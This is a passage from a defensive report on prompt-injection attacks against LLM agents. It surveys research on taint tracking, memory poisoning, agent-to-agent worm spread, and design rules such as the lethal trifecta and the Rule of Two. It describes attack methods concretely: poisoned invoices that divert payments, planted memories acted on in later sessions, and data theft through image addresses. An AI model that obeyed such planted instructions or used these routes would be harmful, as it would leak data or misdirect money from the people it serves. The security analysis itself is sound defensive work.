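In the delivery example, the condition "the ticket confirms delivery" is dirty. Although its amount and account number are clean, the payment inside the branch becomes dirty too, so the verifier can reject it.

An agent that decides as it goes has no written branch to inspect. Labelling the whole context still covers a ticket that falsely reports a delivery, because the request to pay takes the label of everything the model received, including the ticket. But labelling doesn't cover false content that keeps the agent from acting. If a ticket falsely reports that the boxes never came, the agent withholds the payment, so the software has no tool call to check.

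An implicit flow can also leak confidential data. Costa and colleagues accept that someone who can see which tools an agent calls may learn a little about that data. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything confidential, which they consider too restrictive.

### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, April 2026) proposes NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for both kinds of flow in an agent's logs. It builds a provenance graph, a record of where data came from and where it went. Each tool call is a point in the graph, and the connections carry taint labels with a confidence score. The graph can span sessions when an agent stores something and reads it again later. When the log contains a consequential action, NeuroTaint uses the graph to find the dirty sources that could have reached it, and tests each one.

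NeuroTaint first checks how similar the action is to the source. The test that takes the least compute looks for a random code that NeuroTaint attached to the source when the agent first read it. If the code appears in the action, so does some of the source. The next test measures how much wording the two share. NeuroTaint then compares their meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for sentences with similar meanings. It also compares the action with small pieces of the source, because a single malicious paragraph has little effect on the overall meaning of a long web page.

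If the source and the action aren't similar enough, NeuroTaint uses a removal test to look for implicit flow. It replaces the dirty source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action. The prompt that Cai and colleagues print for this test asks the model to make a prediction and rate its own confidence, which is weaker evidence than running the agent again.

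The test also removes only one source at a time. If two tickets falsely confirm a delivery, removing either one leaves the other, and the agent would probably still pay. An attacker could exploit this by sending the same message twice.

To evaluate NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). In half of the scenarios, dirty content is supposed to reach or influence an action. The comparison was with a baseline modelled on FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, recall is the share of real flows it finds, and F1 combines them:

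$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 | 108 | 106 |

NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 implicit flows, and the baseline found 17. Some of those flows may have been easier to find than purely implicit ones. In the paper's main example, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to send the agent's findings to an attacker's web address, and the agent calls a tool with that address. The address appears in both the source and the action, so the flow is at least partly explicit by Cai and colleagues' definition.

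The baseline is weak. A detector that reported a flow in all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's 0.522. On four of the frameworks, the baseline reported nothing and so missed all 40 flows. An agent that labelled its whole context dirty after reading a dirty source should have flagged many of these, so the problem may be how the baseline connected to those frameworks.

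FIDES is also meant to block risky actions before they happen, which doesn't require proof that a particular web page affected a particular report. TaintBench counts it as a false alarm when the baseline flags a harmless report that an agent wrote after reading an unrelated page. A company might still want to block that report if it can't tell the harmless case from a harmful one in time. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark that tests whether an agent's actions were unsafe, the two systems performed almost equally in the basic setting, with F1 scores of 0.994 for NeuroTaint and 0.993 for the baseline.

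NeuroTaint's own false alarms matter more for office work. In TaintBench, it wrongly reported a flow in all 14 harmless scenarios where the source and the action concern the same topic, but in only two of the other 186 harmless scenarios. Most of what the accounts assistant reads and writes is about the same few invoices, so a company could see a much higher false alarm rate than the benchmark's 8%.

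Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios and decided the correct answers themselves, though they fixed those answers before comparing the detectors. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues list both NeuroTaint and FIDES as not yet peer reviewed, and therefore advise readers to discount conclusions in this area. NeuroTaint also audits a run only after it has finished. The audit adds about a quarter of a second per run, which is fast enough for a daily check of the logs, but the accounts assistant will already have made its payments by then.

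### Permissive propagation

Siddiqui and colleagues try to reduce label creep while the agent is still working. Their method, permissive propagation, keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted search result gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives around 8 million. The agent can answer from the trusted result alone, so there is little reason to call its answer dirty.

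With clean and dirty labels, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers using the full context.
2. The software measures how likely the same answer would be if the model had only the clean documents.
3. If the answer is still likely enough, the software discards the dirty documents and runs the model again on what remains.
4. The user gets the second answer, with a clean label.

The measure in step 2 is perplexity, which is 1 when a model gives every token of a text a probability of 100% and rises as the text becomes less likely. For a request $x$, an answer $y$, a full context $C$ and its clean part $C_{\text{clean}}$, the software moves on to step 3 if

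$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, C_{\text{clean}}) - \text{PPL}(y \mid x, C) \leq \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the tolerance. Siddiqui and colleagues set it to 0.2 in their test with agents. If the typical probability of a token in the answer falls from 80% to 70% without the dirty documents, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.43, which is within the tolerance. A fall to 50% would raise it to 2, and the answer would stay dirty.

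The second run makes the method safe. Even if an attacker causes the software to wrongly treat a dirty document as having had no influence, the model writes its final answer without that document. The answer may be worse as a result, but its clean label is still correct.

That guarantee depends on the remaining documents being labelled correctly. Suppose a dirty email led the accounts assistant to look up a particular supplier. If the software labelled the register entry by its source alone, it could discard the email and keep the entry, and the outsider's choice of supplier would remain in a context labelled clean. The entry therefore has to carry the label of the call that fetched it, as in step 4 of the payment.

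Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 40 test conversations with an agent, 20 of which allowed a clean answer. The method recovered the clean label in 17 of those 20 with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a large one. These results are encouraging, but the test is small and each search returned at most two documents. In a larger set of 3,465 questions about news articles, only 647 allowed a cleaner label, and the small model found it for about 57% of them. A cleaner label is also impossible when the accounts assistant needs the amount on an invoice, because no clean document contains that amount.

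Discarding a document can also remove something the answer needed. On the news questions, about 23% of the labels that the small model improved were too generous, so the second run lacked a relevant article. The best tolerance differed between the tests, and values far from it made the results much worse. The extra runs cost money, though only a few are needed with two labels. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the software from recovering a clean label. This makes the agent less useful but doesn't give the attacker control of it.

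If a trusted person repeats what an untrusted source said, the agent can rely on the trusted copy. Siddiqui and colleagues see this side effect as an advantage because the repetition serves as an endorsement. That is reasonable when an IT administrator has checked a command before recommending it, but less so when a colleague forwards a supplier's email without reading it.

Permissive propagation still treats each document's influence as all or nothing. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much information passes from a piece of the input to the output. The method calculates how the output responds to small changes in the input and derives an upper limit on the information that gets through. A computer-checked proof shows that the limit holds under certain assumptions. A company could then ignore dirty text that passes too little information to carry an instruction. It would have to set the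 threshold carefully, because the false delivery ticket needed to convey only a single bit of information, a yes or a no, to release a payment.

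## Dirty content that is stored and read back later

When a session ends, the software discards the accounts assistant's context and its label, but anything the assistant saved remains. If the assistant read a stranger's email and saved an unlabeled note about it, the next session loads the note into a clean context as if it were the assistant's own record.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note about the page in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note and sends the list.

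Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often models drop the source of outside content when they write memories. They had six small open models write memories from AgentDojo cases, using a prompt that asked for helpful notes but not for sources. Each model presented outside content as the user's own history or as an approved way of working in at least 95.8% of the malicious cases. The prompt made this likely, so the rate is not an estimate for all agents. Losing the source didn't always lead to harm. With memories from one of the larger models, the agent took the attacker's action in 49% of cases.

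### From writing to action

An attack through stored data has to get through four steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What the attacker has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves something after reading dirty content | The saved text keeps the attacker's meaning, though not necessarily the wording |
| Storage | Keeps the item, perhaps merging or revising it | The item survives until a suitable request arrives |
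| Retrieval | Loads saved items for a later request | The attacker's item is among them |
| Action | Answers or calls a tool | The item changes what the agent does |

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways agents write to memory, all of which an attacker can use. An agent may obey a command to remember something, even when the command is in a web page. It may have standing instructions to save useful facts, in which case an attacker only needs to supply a plausible false one. When its context fills up, it may condense the conversation into a summary, and an attacker can repeat a claim until the summarizing model treats it as important. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which may include a step the attacker added. If the agent later revises the procedure, it may treat every step that ran without an error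 as validated, which makes the attacker's step harder to remove.

If the item survives in storage, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieval} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{retrieval})$$

Researchers often report one of these factors as the "attack success rate". In a study where the attacker writes directly to the store, the first factor is fixed at 1.

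### The agent's long-term memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks by someone who controls only a document that the user gives to an assistant. The attacker can't read or edit the assistant's memory and takes no part in the later conversation. The researchers used one language model to write a reusable attack text and another to criticize its failures, then added the text to news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. Of the 700 combinations of document and planted memory, 200 were meant to change how an agent used its tools.

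For the later steps, the researchers themselves added planted memories to a store of harmless ones, so that every model was tested on the same number of cases. Half of the new requests were about the same subject as the planted memory. The table shows results for three of the six models on the tool-use cases, where the model wrote to memory with its own tool.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
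|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the planted memory | 91.5% | 6.5% | 88.5% |
| Memory loaded, related request | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Acted on it once loaded, related request | 79% | 60% | 80% |
| Memory loaded, unrelated request | 13% | 14% | 15% |
| Acted on it once loaded, unrelated request | 13% | 6% | 11% |

The models differed most in the first step, writing the memory. Claude usually refused to write it but often acted on an existing one. Across all six models, a loaded memory was acted on in 60% to 89% of related requests. The paper's abstract gives this range, which a reader could mistake for the success rate of the whole attack. The whole attack succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tool-use cases, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

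The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.5 wrote far fewer planted memories when the researchers gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model. OpenClaw wrote the attacker's content to memory in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Once written, the content influenced a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it.

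Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so this test shows that the method works on real products but doesn't measure how often a new attack would work.

### A company knowledge base

Many companies let an agent search a collection of documents and put the most relevant passages into its context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Kaplan (2026), in *We regret to inform you the agent did exactly what you asked*, built a small example for Origin, a security company that monitors agents. In it, an invented logistics firm has a feed of one-line notices, and its assistant answers each question using the five most relevant notices. Kaplan wrote false notices about 50 facts, such as which carrier may ship expensive electronics. Each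 false notice began with the question an employee would probably ask, which made the search rank it highly.

Five false notices for each fact changed all 50 answers, while a single notice was not enough to change some of them. The assistant reads five notices, so the false ones could fill every place and leave the true one out. The attacker writes directly to the feed in this setup, which Kaplan calls contrived. Kaplan adds that an outsider might have such access because a maintenance contractor may publish notices about closed loading bays. By the writer test, such a feed is dirty even though it is internal.

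The false notices follow a method from PoisonedRAG, an earlier and larger study. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports a success rate of roughly 90% for PoisonedRAG with five malicious texts per question. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that PoisonedRAG's attacker can also put texts directly into the database. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one document per question but still assumes that the document gets into the collection.

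An attacker may need only a few documents. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), a single malicious rule made up 1.6% of the knowledge base, and the search returned it for about 85% of the prompts. The 85% figure covers only retrieval, not what the model did with the rule.

These rates therefore apply to an attacker who can already add content to the collection. Some companies let outsiders do this without meaning to, as Salesforce's customers did with the public form in ForcedLeak. If only staff can edit the collection, the attacker first has to get an employee or an agent to save the document, and the experiments don't measure how hard that is.

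### Messages between agents

Suppose the accounts assistant asks the company's purchasing agent whether an order has arrived. The purchasing agent has just read a supplier's web page, so its reply is dirty, but it looks like an ordinary internal message to the accounts assistant. If the assistant saves the reply and later repeats it to a third agent, the supplier's text has passed between agents twice without being labeled dirty.

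Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread in an experiment in *Mind Viruses*. The agents lose their context between sessions and rely on files to continue their work. In each session, two agents exchange text messages. The researchers count an agent as infected if, after the session, its files contain most of the planted idea and directions likely to make the agent pass it on when it next starts. They pair an infected agent with several uninfected ones in parallel to estimate the chance of infection in each generation.

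Whether an idea keeps spreading depends on that chance and on the number of contacts. If an infected agent meets $k$ uninfected agents before somebody cleans its files, and infects each with probability $p$, it infects $kp$ agents on average. The number of infected agents grows at first if

$$kp > 1$$

With ten meetings and a 20% chance each time, every infected agent infects two others. With a 5% chance, the spread dies out.

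In Zhang and colleagues' *AgentWorm* (2026), the attack arrives in a message and ends up in a file called AGENTS.md, which the software loads into the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session. The infected agent then sends the attack to other agents. If one of them does not comply at first, the infected agent writes follow-up messages to persuade it. The attacker only has to get a message to the first agent. In Agent Smith, an earlier simulation described in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attacker instead starts by placing a malicious image in one agent's memory.

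This can happen even if the agents never talk to each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants that belong to different people and only read and write shared documents at their users' request. It also mentions a test by Wu and colleagues of whether poisoned files could spread between coding agents through social media posts, in which the attack never reached a second generation. Spread is possible, then, but getting an agent to save something is easier than getting it to save something that the next agent will also save and pass on.

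Other companies' agents are outsiders by the writer test, so their messages should be labelled dirty on arrival. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a company can't see or control how a compromise spreads through another company's agents. Within a company, each message can carry the combined label of everything its sender had read. Such restrictions have a drawback. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* summarizes research showing that some defences that slow the spread of a compromise also make agents worse at working together.

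### Saving the label with the data

The remedy is to store a label with every item and restore it when an agent loads the item. The software has to write the label, because a model could copy a false one from dirty text. In Xu and colleagues' system, the words "user confirmed" in a note have no effect unless the software has recorded a confirmation. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a memory entry with a digital signature, a record of its origin and a label assigned when the entry was written. The signature would reveal later tampering, but not whether the original text was harmful.

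Louck labels data clean or dirty by the channel it arrived through, and anything the agent derives from dirty data is also dirty. A dirty item can determine a payee or recipient only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value or the user authorizes that specific action. In Louck's benchmark, no attack succeeded against this design, while up to 68% of attacks that disguised an item's origin succeeded against other defences. The result depends on correct channel labels, and the design still lets dirty notes influence ordinary answers.

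A company that starts saving labels will already have years of unlabelled notes. Xu and colleagues' system gives an item with no recorded source the lowest level of trust, which is safe but makes most of the old notes unusable for payments until somebody checks them. Labelling all the old notes clean would also mark any attack already in them as clean.

Summaries of many sources are a second difficulty. A single label for a whole session would bring label creep into the memory, so *AgentKernel* (2026) labels individual items. Xu and colleagues go further and label each claim that matters to an action. A claim $q$ gets no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

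$$\text{authority}(q) \leq \min_{o \,\in\, \text{sources}(q)} \text{authority}(o)$$

A note might combine a supplier's bank account number from the register with an amount from an email. Under this rule, the account number can stay clean while the amount is dirty. The software has to match each claim to its sources, which is easier for account numbers and web addresses than for a paraphrased opinion. When the match is uncertain, the software records all the possible sources and gives the claim the trust level of the least trusted one.

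A summary can also be wrong when all of its sources are clean. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites research in which models saved permissions that nobody had given, even without an attack. If the accounts assistant wrongly notes, from clean sources, that a manager has approved all payments under €5,000, the note is still labeled clean under the rule for combining labels.

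Both dirty and clean labels can cause problems if they never expire. A permanent dirty label keeps useful information out of decisions. In *PerMIT* (2026), the software makes a trusted copy of a dirty item only after showing the item to the user and getting confirmation, and it leaves the original unchanged. But if the clean label is permanent, last year's confirmation of a supplier's bank account still counts after the supplier has closed the account. Xu and colleagues allow a confirmation to have an expiry date and a spending limit. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also recommends version histories and rollback, so that a company can undo bad writes.

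Even a correct label may be hard to use well. Karunanidhi added plain false statements to an agent's memory, and accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored items, and all were correctly labelled untrusted. The system, which Karunanidhi's company develops, ranked items by a mix of relevance and trust. At the original setting, the label could offset a relevance advantage of at most 0.175, but the attacker gained 0.32 in relevance by phrasing the false statements like the test questions.

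Giving trust more weight restored much of the accuracy. It also pushed almost all untrusted items out of the results, and accuracy dropped to about 4% when the right answer was in an untrusted item. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the loaded items may be untrusted, but has not tested the idea.

### SPA

*SPA*, by Dylan Girrens and Guangjing Wang (August 2026), applies saved labels to an agent that works for the same user over several requests. It begins with a case close to the accounts assistant's. On Monday, a user asks the agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed on Monday. The planner may follow the instruction if it reads it, and the payment may go to the attacker's account even if the planner never reads the account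 number.

SPA's planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never sees a tool's results. It writes in a small language with six kinds of step: load a saved item, call a tool, ask a quarantined model to read some text, show something to the user, choose between branches, and repeat. When a plan finishes, the software stores each result's content with a label and a description. The planner wrote most of the description as part of the plan, before the content arrived, so the attacker could not have influenced that part through the invoice.

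Tuesday's request then goes as follows:

1. The planner receives the request, the list of tools and the descriptions of saved items. It can see that an Acme invoice exists but not what is in it.
2. It writes a plan to load the invoice, have the quarantined model extract the account number and amount, and make the payment.
3. The verifier restores the invoice's stored label, which is dirty, and the extracted account number and amount inherit it.
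4. The company's policy requires clean data for payments, so the verifier rejects the plan before any tool runs.

The planner gets no second attempt, because repeated feedback from the verifier could help it get an unsafe plan approved. The attack fails, but the user's invoice also remains unpaid. A genuine invoice would go unpaid in the same way.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on a new version, AgentDojo-MQ, in which they split each task into two to five requests. The attacker planted instructions in tool results and knew which tools the attack needed. The single-request version had 949 attack runs.

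| Configuration | Benign utility, one request | Attack success, one request | Benign utility, several requests | Attack success, several requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks, planner sees saved content | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| No label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

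Hiding the saved content reduced benign utility by only 3.4 percentage points. When an earlier result was available, the planner still found one in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them.

The label checks reduced benign utility much more, by almost half, mainly because the verifier rejected plans that passed a tool's output to an action requiring cleaner data. In the single-request test, the verifier stopped about 53% of runs. The checks prevented four successful attacks out of 949, all on the same banking task. With several requests, two of the remaining successful attacks were on travel tasks where the verifier had already rejected the plan, so AgentDojo's scoring probably overstates the attack success rate in that setting.

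These results provide little evidence about how well saved labels stop delayed attacks. Attacks rarely succeeded even when the planner could read saved content and nothing checked the labels, so the labels had little to prevent. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack is a weak test of delayed poisoning. A better test would plant an account number and check where the money went the next day.

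SPA also has a stricter mode that hides the installed tools' descriptions from the planner, in case a supplier has written a malicious one. The planner invents the tools it needs, and a separate step matches them to installed tools. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, and benign utility fell below 15% even without label checks.

Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost utility with endorsements that apply only to a particular use. For example, an employee could confirm Acme's account number for Tuesday's payment while the rest of the saved invoice stayed dirty.

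## Tracing paths from dirty content to harmful actions

SPA's verifier checks one plan at a time, after a user has made a request. Before the owners of the accounts assistant switch it on, they can ask a broader question, which is what an outsider could get it to do. Answering it takes four steps:

1. List every dirty source the agent can read.
2. List every consequential action, meaning a tool call that can cause harm, such as sending, paying, deleting or running code.
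3. Find every path by which a source on the first list could affect an action on the second.
4. Cut each path or guard it.

A company can cut a path, making it impossible to follow, for example by taking away one of the agent's tools. It can also leave the path open but guard it with a check before the action, such as having a person approve each payment.

In *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) reduce attacks on agents to the same pattern, in which untrusted input enters a system, a language model processes it, and the result goes to a tool. They work on an NVIDIA team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and they advise designers to assume that prompt injection will succeed. On that assumption, the owners in step 3 only need to know whether a text can reach the model, not how likely the model is to obey it.

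How hard step 3 is depends on the agent. If a program always calls the same tools in the same order, its designers know the whole data flow in advance. An agent that runs in a loop can call its tools in any order, and Lynch and Harang point out that the number of possible paths then grows exponentially. The accounts assistant has seven tools, so the number of possible sequences of five calls is

$$7^5 = 16{,}807$$

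There are too many possible paths from dirty content to harmful actions to review them all, but it is enough to pair each source the assistant can read with each action it can take. Once the assistant has read anything dirty, its whole context is dirty, so any source might affect any action that follows.

Builders can easily leave actions off the list. Lynch and Harang warn them that they probably have more tools than they think, and their diagram of an agent's outputs includes text that a browser displays, log entries and items saved to memory. ForcedLeak relied on one such output, an image in the agent's answer.

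### Paths through the accounts assistant

The assistant has four dirty sources: supplier emails with their invoices, support tickets, web pages, and any notes it saved after reading these. It can take five actions that matter: make a payment, send an email, open a web page, show an answer on an employee's screen, and save a note. That gives 20 pairs of source and action, and the table shows six of them.

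| Dirty source | What the attacker writes | Action | Result | How to cut or guard the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | A request to send the supplier register to an "auditor" | Sends an email | **The attacker steals data** | Let the tool send only to staff addresses |
| Invoice in an email | A notice that the supplier has a new bank account | Makes a payment | **The payment goes to the attacker, and no data leaves** | Take account numbers only from the register |
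| Support ticket | A false report that half the goods arrived broken | Makes a payment | An honest supplier gets too little | Have a person check the ticket against the delivery record |
| Web page | An instruction to open an address with the register's contents added to it | Opens a web page | The attacker steals data | Let the tool open only addresses on a fixed list |
| Invoice in an email | An instruction to add an image with payment terms in its address | Shows an answer | The attacker steals data | Show answers as plain text |
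| Saved note about an email | An account number that the note attributes to a supplier | Makes a payment in a later session | The payment goes to the attacker | Restore the note's dirty label and ask for confirmation |

In the second row, the attacker doesn't need to learn anything confidential. The company can cut that path by making the payment tool accept a supplier's register entry instead of an account number. A false invoice could still affect which supplier the assistant pays and how much, so the company might also limit each payment to the value of the purchase order.

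Restricting actions tends to save work. If the email tool can send only to staff, content from the four dirty sources can't make it send data directly to a stranger, so the company doesn't have to consider each source separately. But the assistant can then no longer answer suppliers, which matters if the company wanted it for that.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, offers a way to decide which paths to deal with first. It defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another person or system has to make an independent decision. If the company lets the assistant pay up to €2,000 without approval but doesn't limit the number of payments, the assistant could make 40 payments in a week, and the maximum would be at least €80,000. A weekly limit would therefore reduce the maximum more than a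 slightly lower limit on each payment.

The guide also warns that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't undo what the agent has already read. If a ticket has led the accounts assistant to load the register, an employee can refuse the email to the "auditor", but the bank details are still in the assistant's context. The assistant could still disclose them by opening a web page.

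### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Many people connect tools to an agent without drawing up a table like this. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave them a shorter test in June of that year. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, by any mechanism that could bring text or images under an attacker's control to the model
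- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data

Together, these form a complete path from dirty content, through private data, to the outside. Removing any one of them breaks the path. External communication includes any web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link the agent gives the user to click.

Willison wrote mainly for people who combine tools through MCP. A single email tool may provide all three conditions, or three tools from different suppliers may each provide one, in which case no supplier can notice the problem. He lists 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023, and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left. People who assemble their own tools have no vendor to do this for them, so Willison advises them to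 avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers more kinds of harm. Its starting point was the lethal trifecta, along with a rule that developers of the Chromium browser follow when their code handles untrusted input. An agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
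- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, for example by paying, deleting or editing. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, Meta says the agent must not work autonomously and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta intends the rule to apply "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection".

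Suppose the company removes the accounts assistant's email and web tools and shows its answers as plain text. The assistant then has practically no way to send data out, so the lethal trifecta no longer applies. But it can still read a false invoice and pay the wrong account. Under Meta's rule, it still has all three properties, because the payment system is sensitive and a payment changes state, so a person has to supervise it.

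| Attack | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket causes the agent to email the supplier register to a stranger | Covers it | Covers it |
| An invoice diverts a payment | Does not cover it | Covers it |
| A web page causes the agent to delete a company's files | Does not cover it | Covers it |
| A web page causes an isolated agent to post spam | Does not cover it | Permits the agent |
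| A false ticket makes the agent's summary wrong | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |

Meta names the last two kinds of harm among the rule's limitations. Its purpose is to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The designers could remove property A by letting the bot process only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. They could remove B by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. Or they could restrict C by letting the bot send new emails only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

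The first two options are hard to use with a real inbox. According to mbgsec's weblog commentary *Agents Rule of Two*, the bot would have to tell spam, which is untrusted, from private email, which is sensitive. No filter can fully separate the two, because a message from the user's doctor would be labelled both dirty and confidential. A bot that reads ordinary mail will therefore usually have both A and B, and its designers will have to control what it sends.

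### Whether any two properties are safe

Willison (2025), in his *Prompt injection* series, welcomed Meta's rule. He wrote that the lethal trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers changes of state, which can cause other harms he considered even nastier. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled each overlap of two properties "safe", when an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private systems or data. He acknowledged that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

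Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, even one that isn't private. An agent without B may freely write to and communicate with systems, but only those that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tightly closed sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". Willison still considered the rule the best practical advice available to people building agents.

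Ayzenberg's reply answers much of the objection, but it makes B harder to assess because designers now have to know every system an agent could affect, even indirectly. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) relays Adnan Khan's account of an attack on the coding assistant Cline. The attack began with the title of an issue, a report that outsiders can post on the code-sharing site GitHub, and reached the software that Cline released to its users. The agent that read the title was assigned to sort issues, which doesn't sound like access to a sensitive system.

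Even a well-isolated agent with A and C can harm other people. Meta's example is a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms, using a browser without the user's logged-in accounts. A malicious page could make the assistant submit hundreds of false enquiries to somebody else's site. The assistant could also reveal whatever the user typed in the original request, so Meta would limit the private information it receives and warn the user how it might share their data.

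An agent with A and B but not C can still mislead its user into taking a harmful action. It might read a false invoice and report that a supplier has changed banks, and an employee might then make the payment by hand. Lynch and Harang show a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot, in which an outsider's email leads the assistant to ask an employee who enquires about payroll for their username and password. Meta's travel assistant has the same two properties, and a person has to confirm every booking. That confirmation helps only if the person has information besides the agent's own account.

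An agent with B and C but not A is safe from outsiders as long as everything it reads is clean. Meta's example is an agent that writes and runs code on a company's internal systems. Designers would filter its inputs by author and have people review material that the filter wrongly excluded. According to the mbgsec commentary, this probably wouldn't work, because most code changes aren't digitally signed. A single dirty file mislabelled as clean would give the agent all three properties without supervision.

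So none of the pairs is safe in general, although each rules out some serious attacks. Meta calls the rule a supplement to ordinary security principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program no more access than its task needs.

Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session. It might begin with A and C to search the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The change has to be one-way because the web pages stay in the context. For the same reason, the designers would have to switch off every other action that changes state. If the agent could save a note about the internal files, a later session might send it out.

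### OpenAI's sources and sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same kind of analysis in software security terms. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). OpenAI's examples of sinks are sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool. The UT Austin slides apply OpenAI's framing to coding agents. The sinks in the slides include the command line and cloud services, and the things at risk include the user's time and budget.

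A sink is dangerous only in some contexts, so pairing every source with every action overstates the danger a little. The accounts assistant can open a bank's page of exchange rates without harm, but opening an address that contains the supplier register would be harmful. The company could therefore allow the tool in general and check what data each request would send.

OpenAI's safeguard for ChatGPT, Safe Url, is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks, and page visits in OpenAI's browser, Atlas.

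The argument for controlling the sink is that dirty text has become harder to recognise. OpenAI compares the most effective attacks to social engineering, in which a fraudster deceives a person with a plausible story. One 2025 email posed as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting. It listed routine tasks and stated that the reader's assistant had full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". When a user asked ChatGPT to research their emails about a new employee process, the attack worked in 50% of tests. To block an email like this, a filter would have to detect that the story is false, often without the information needed to do so.

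OpenAI models its defence on how companies treat customer service staff. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and some employees will believe them. The company's software therefore limits the refunds a customer can receive, whether or not the employee spots the lie.

OpenAI says that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is for the rest. It gives no figures for either defense, so readers can't tell how many attacks get past both. Safe Url deals only with information being sent out. To stop the invoice that diverts a payment, the accounts assistant would need a control more like the refund limit.

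### EchoLeak

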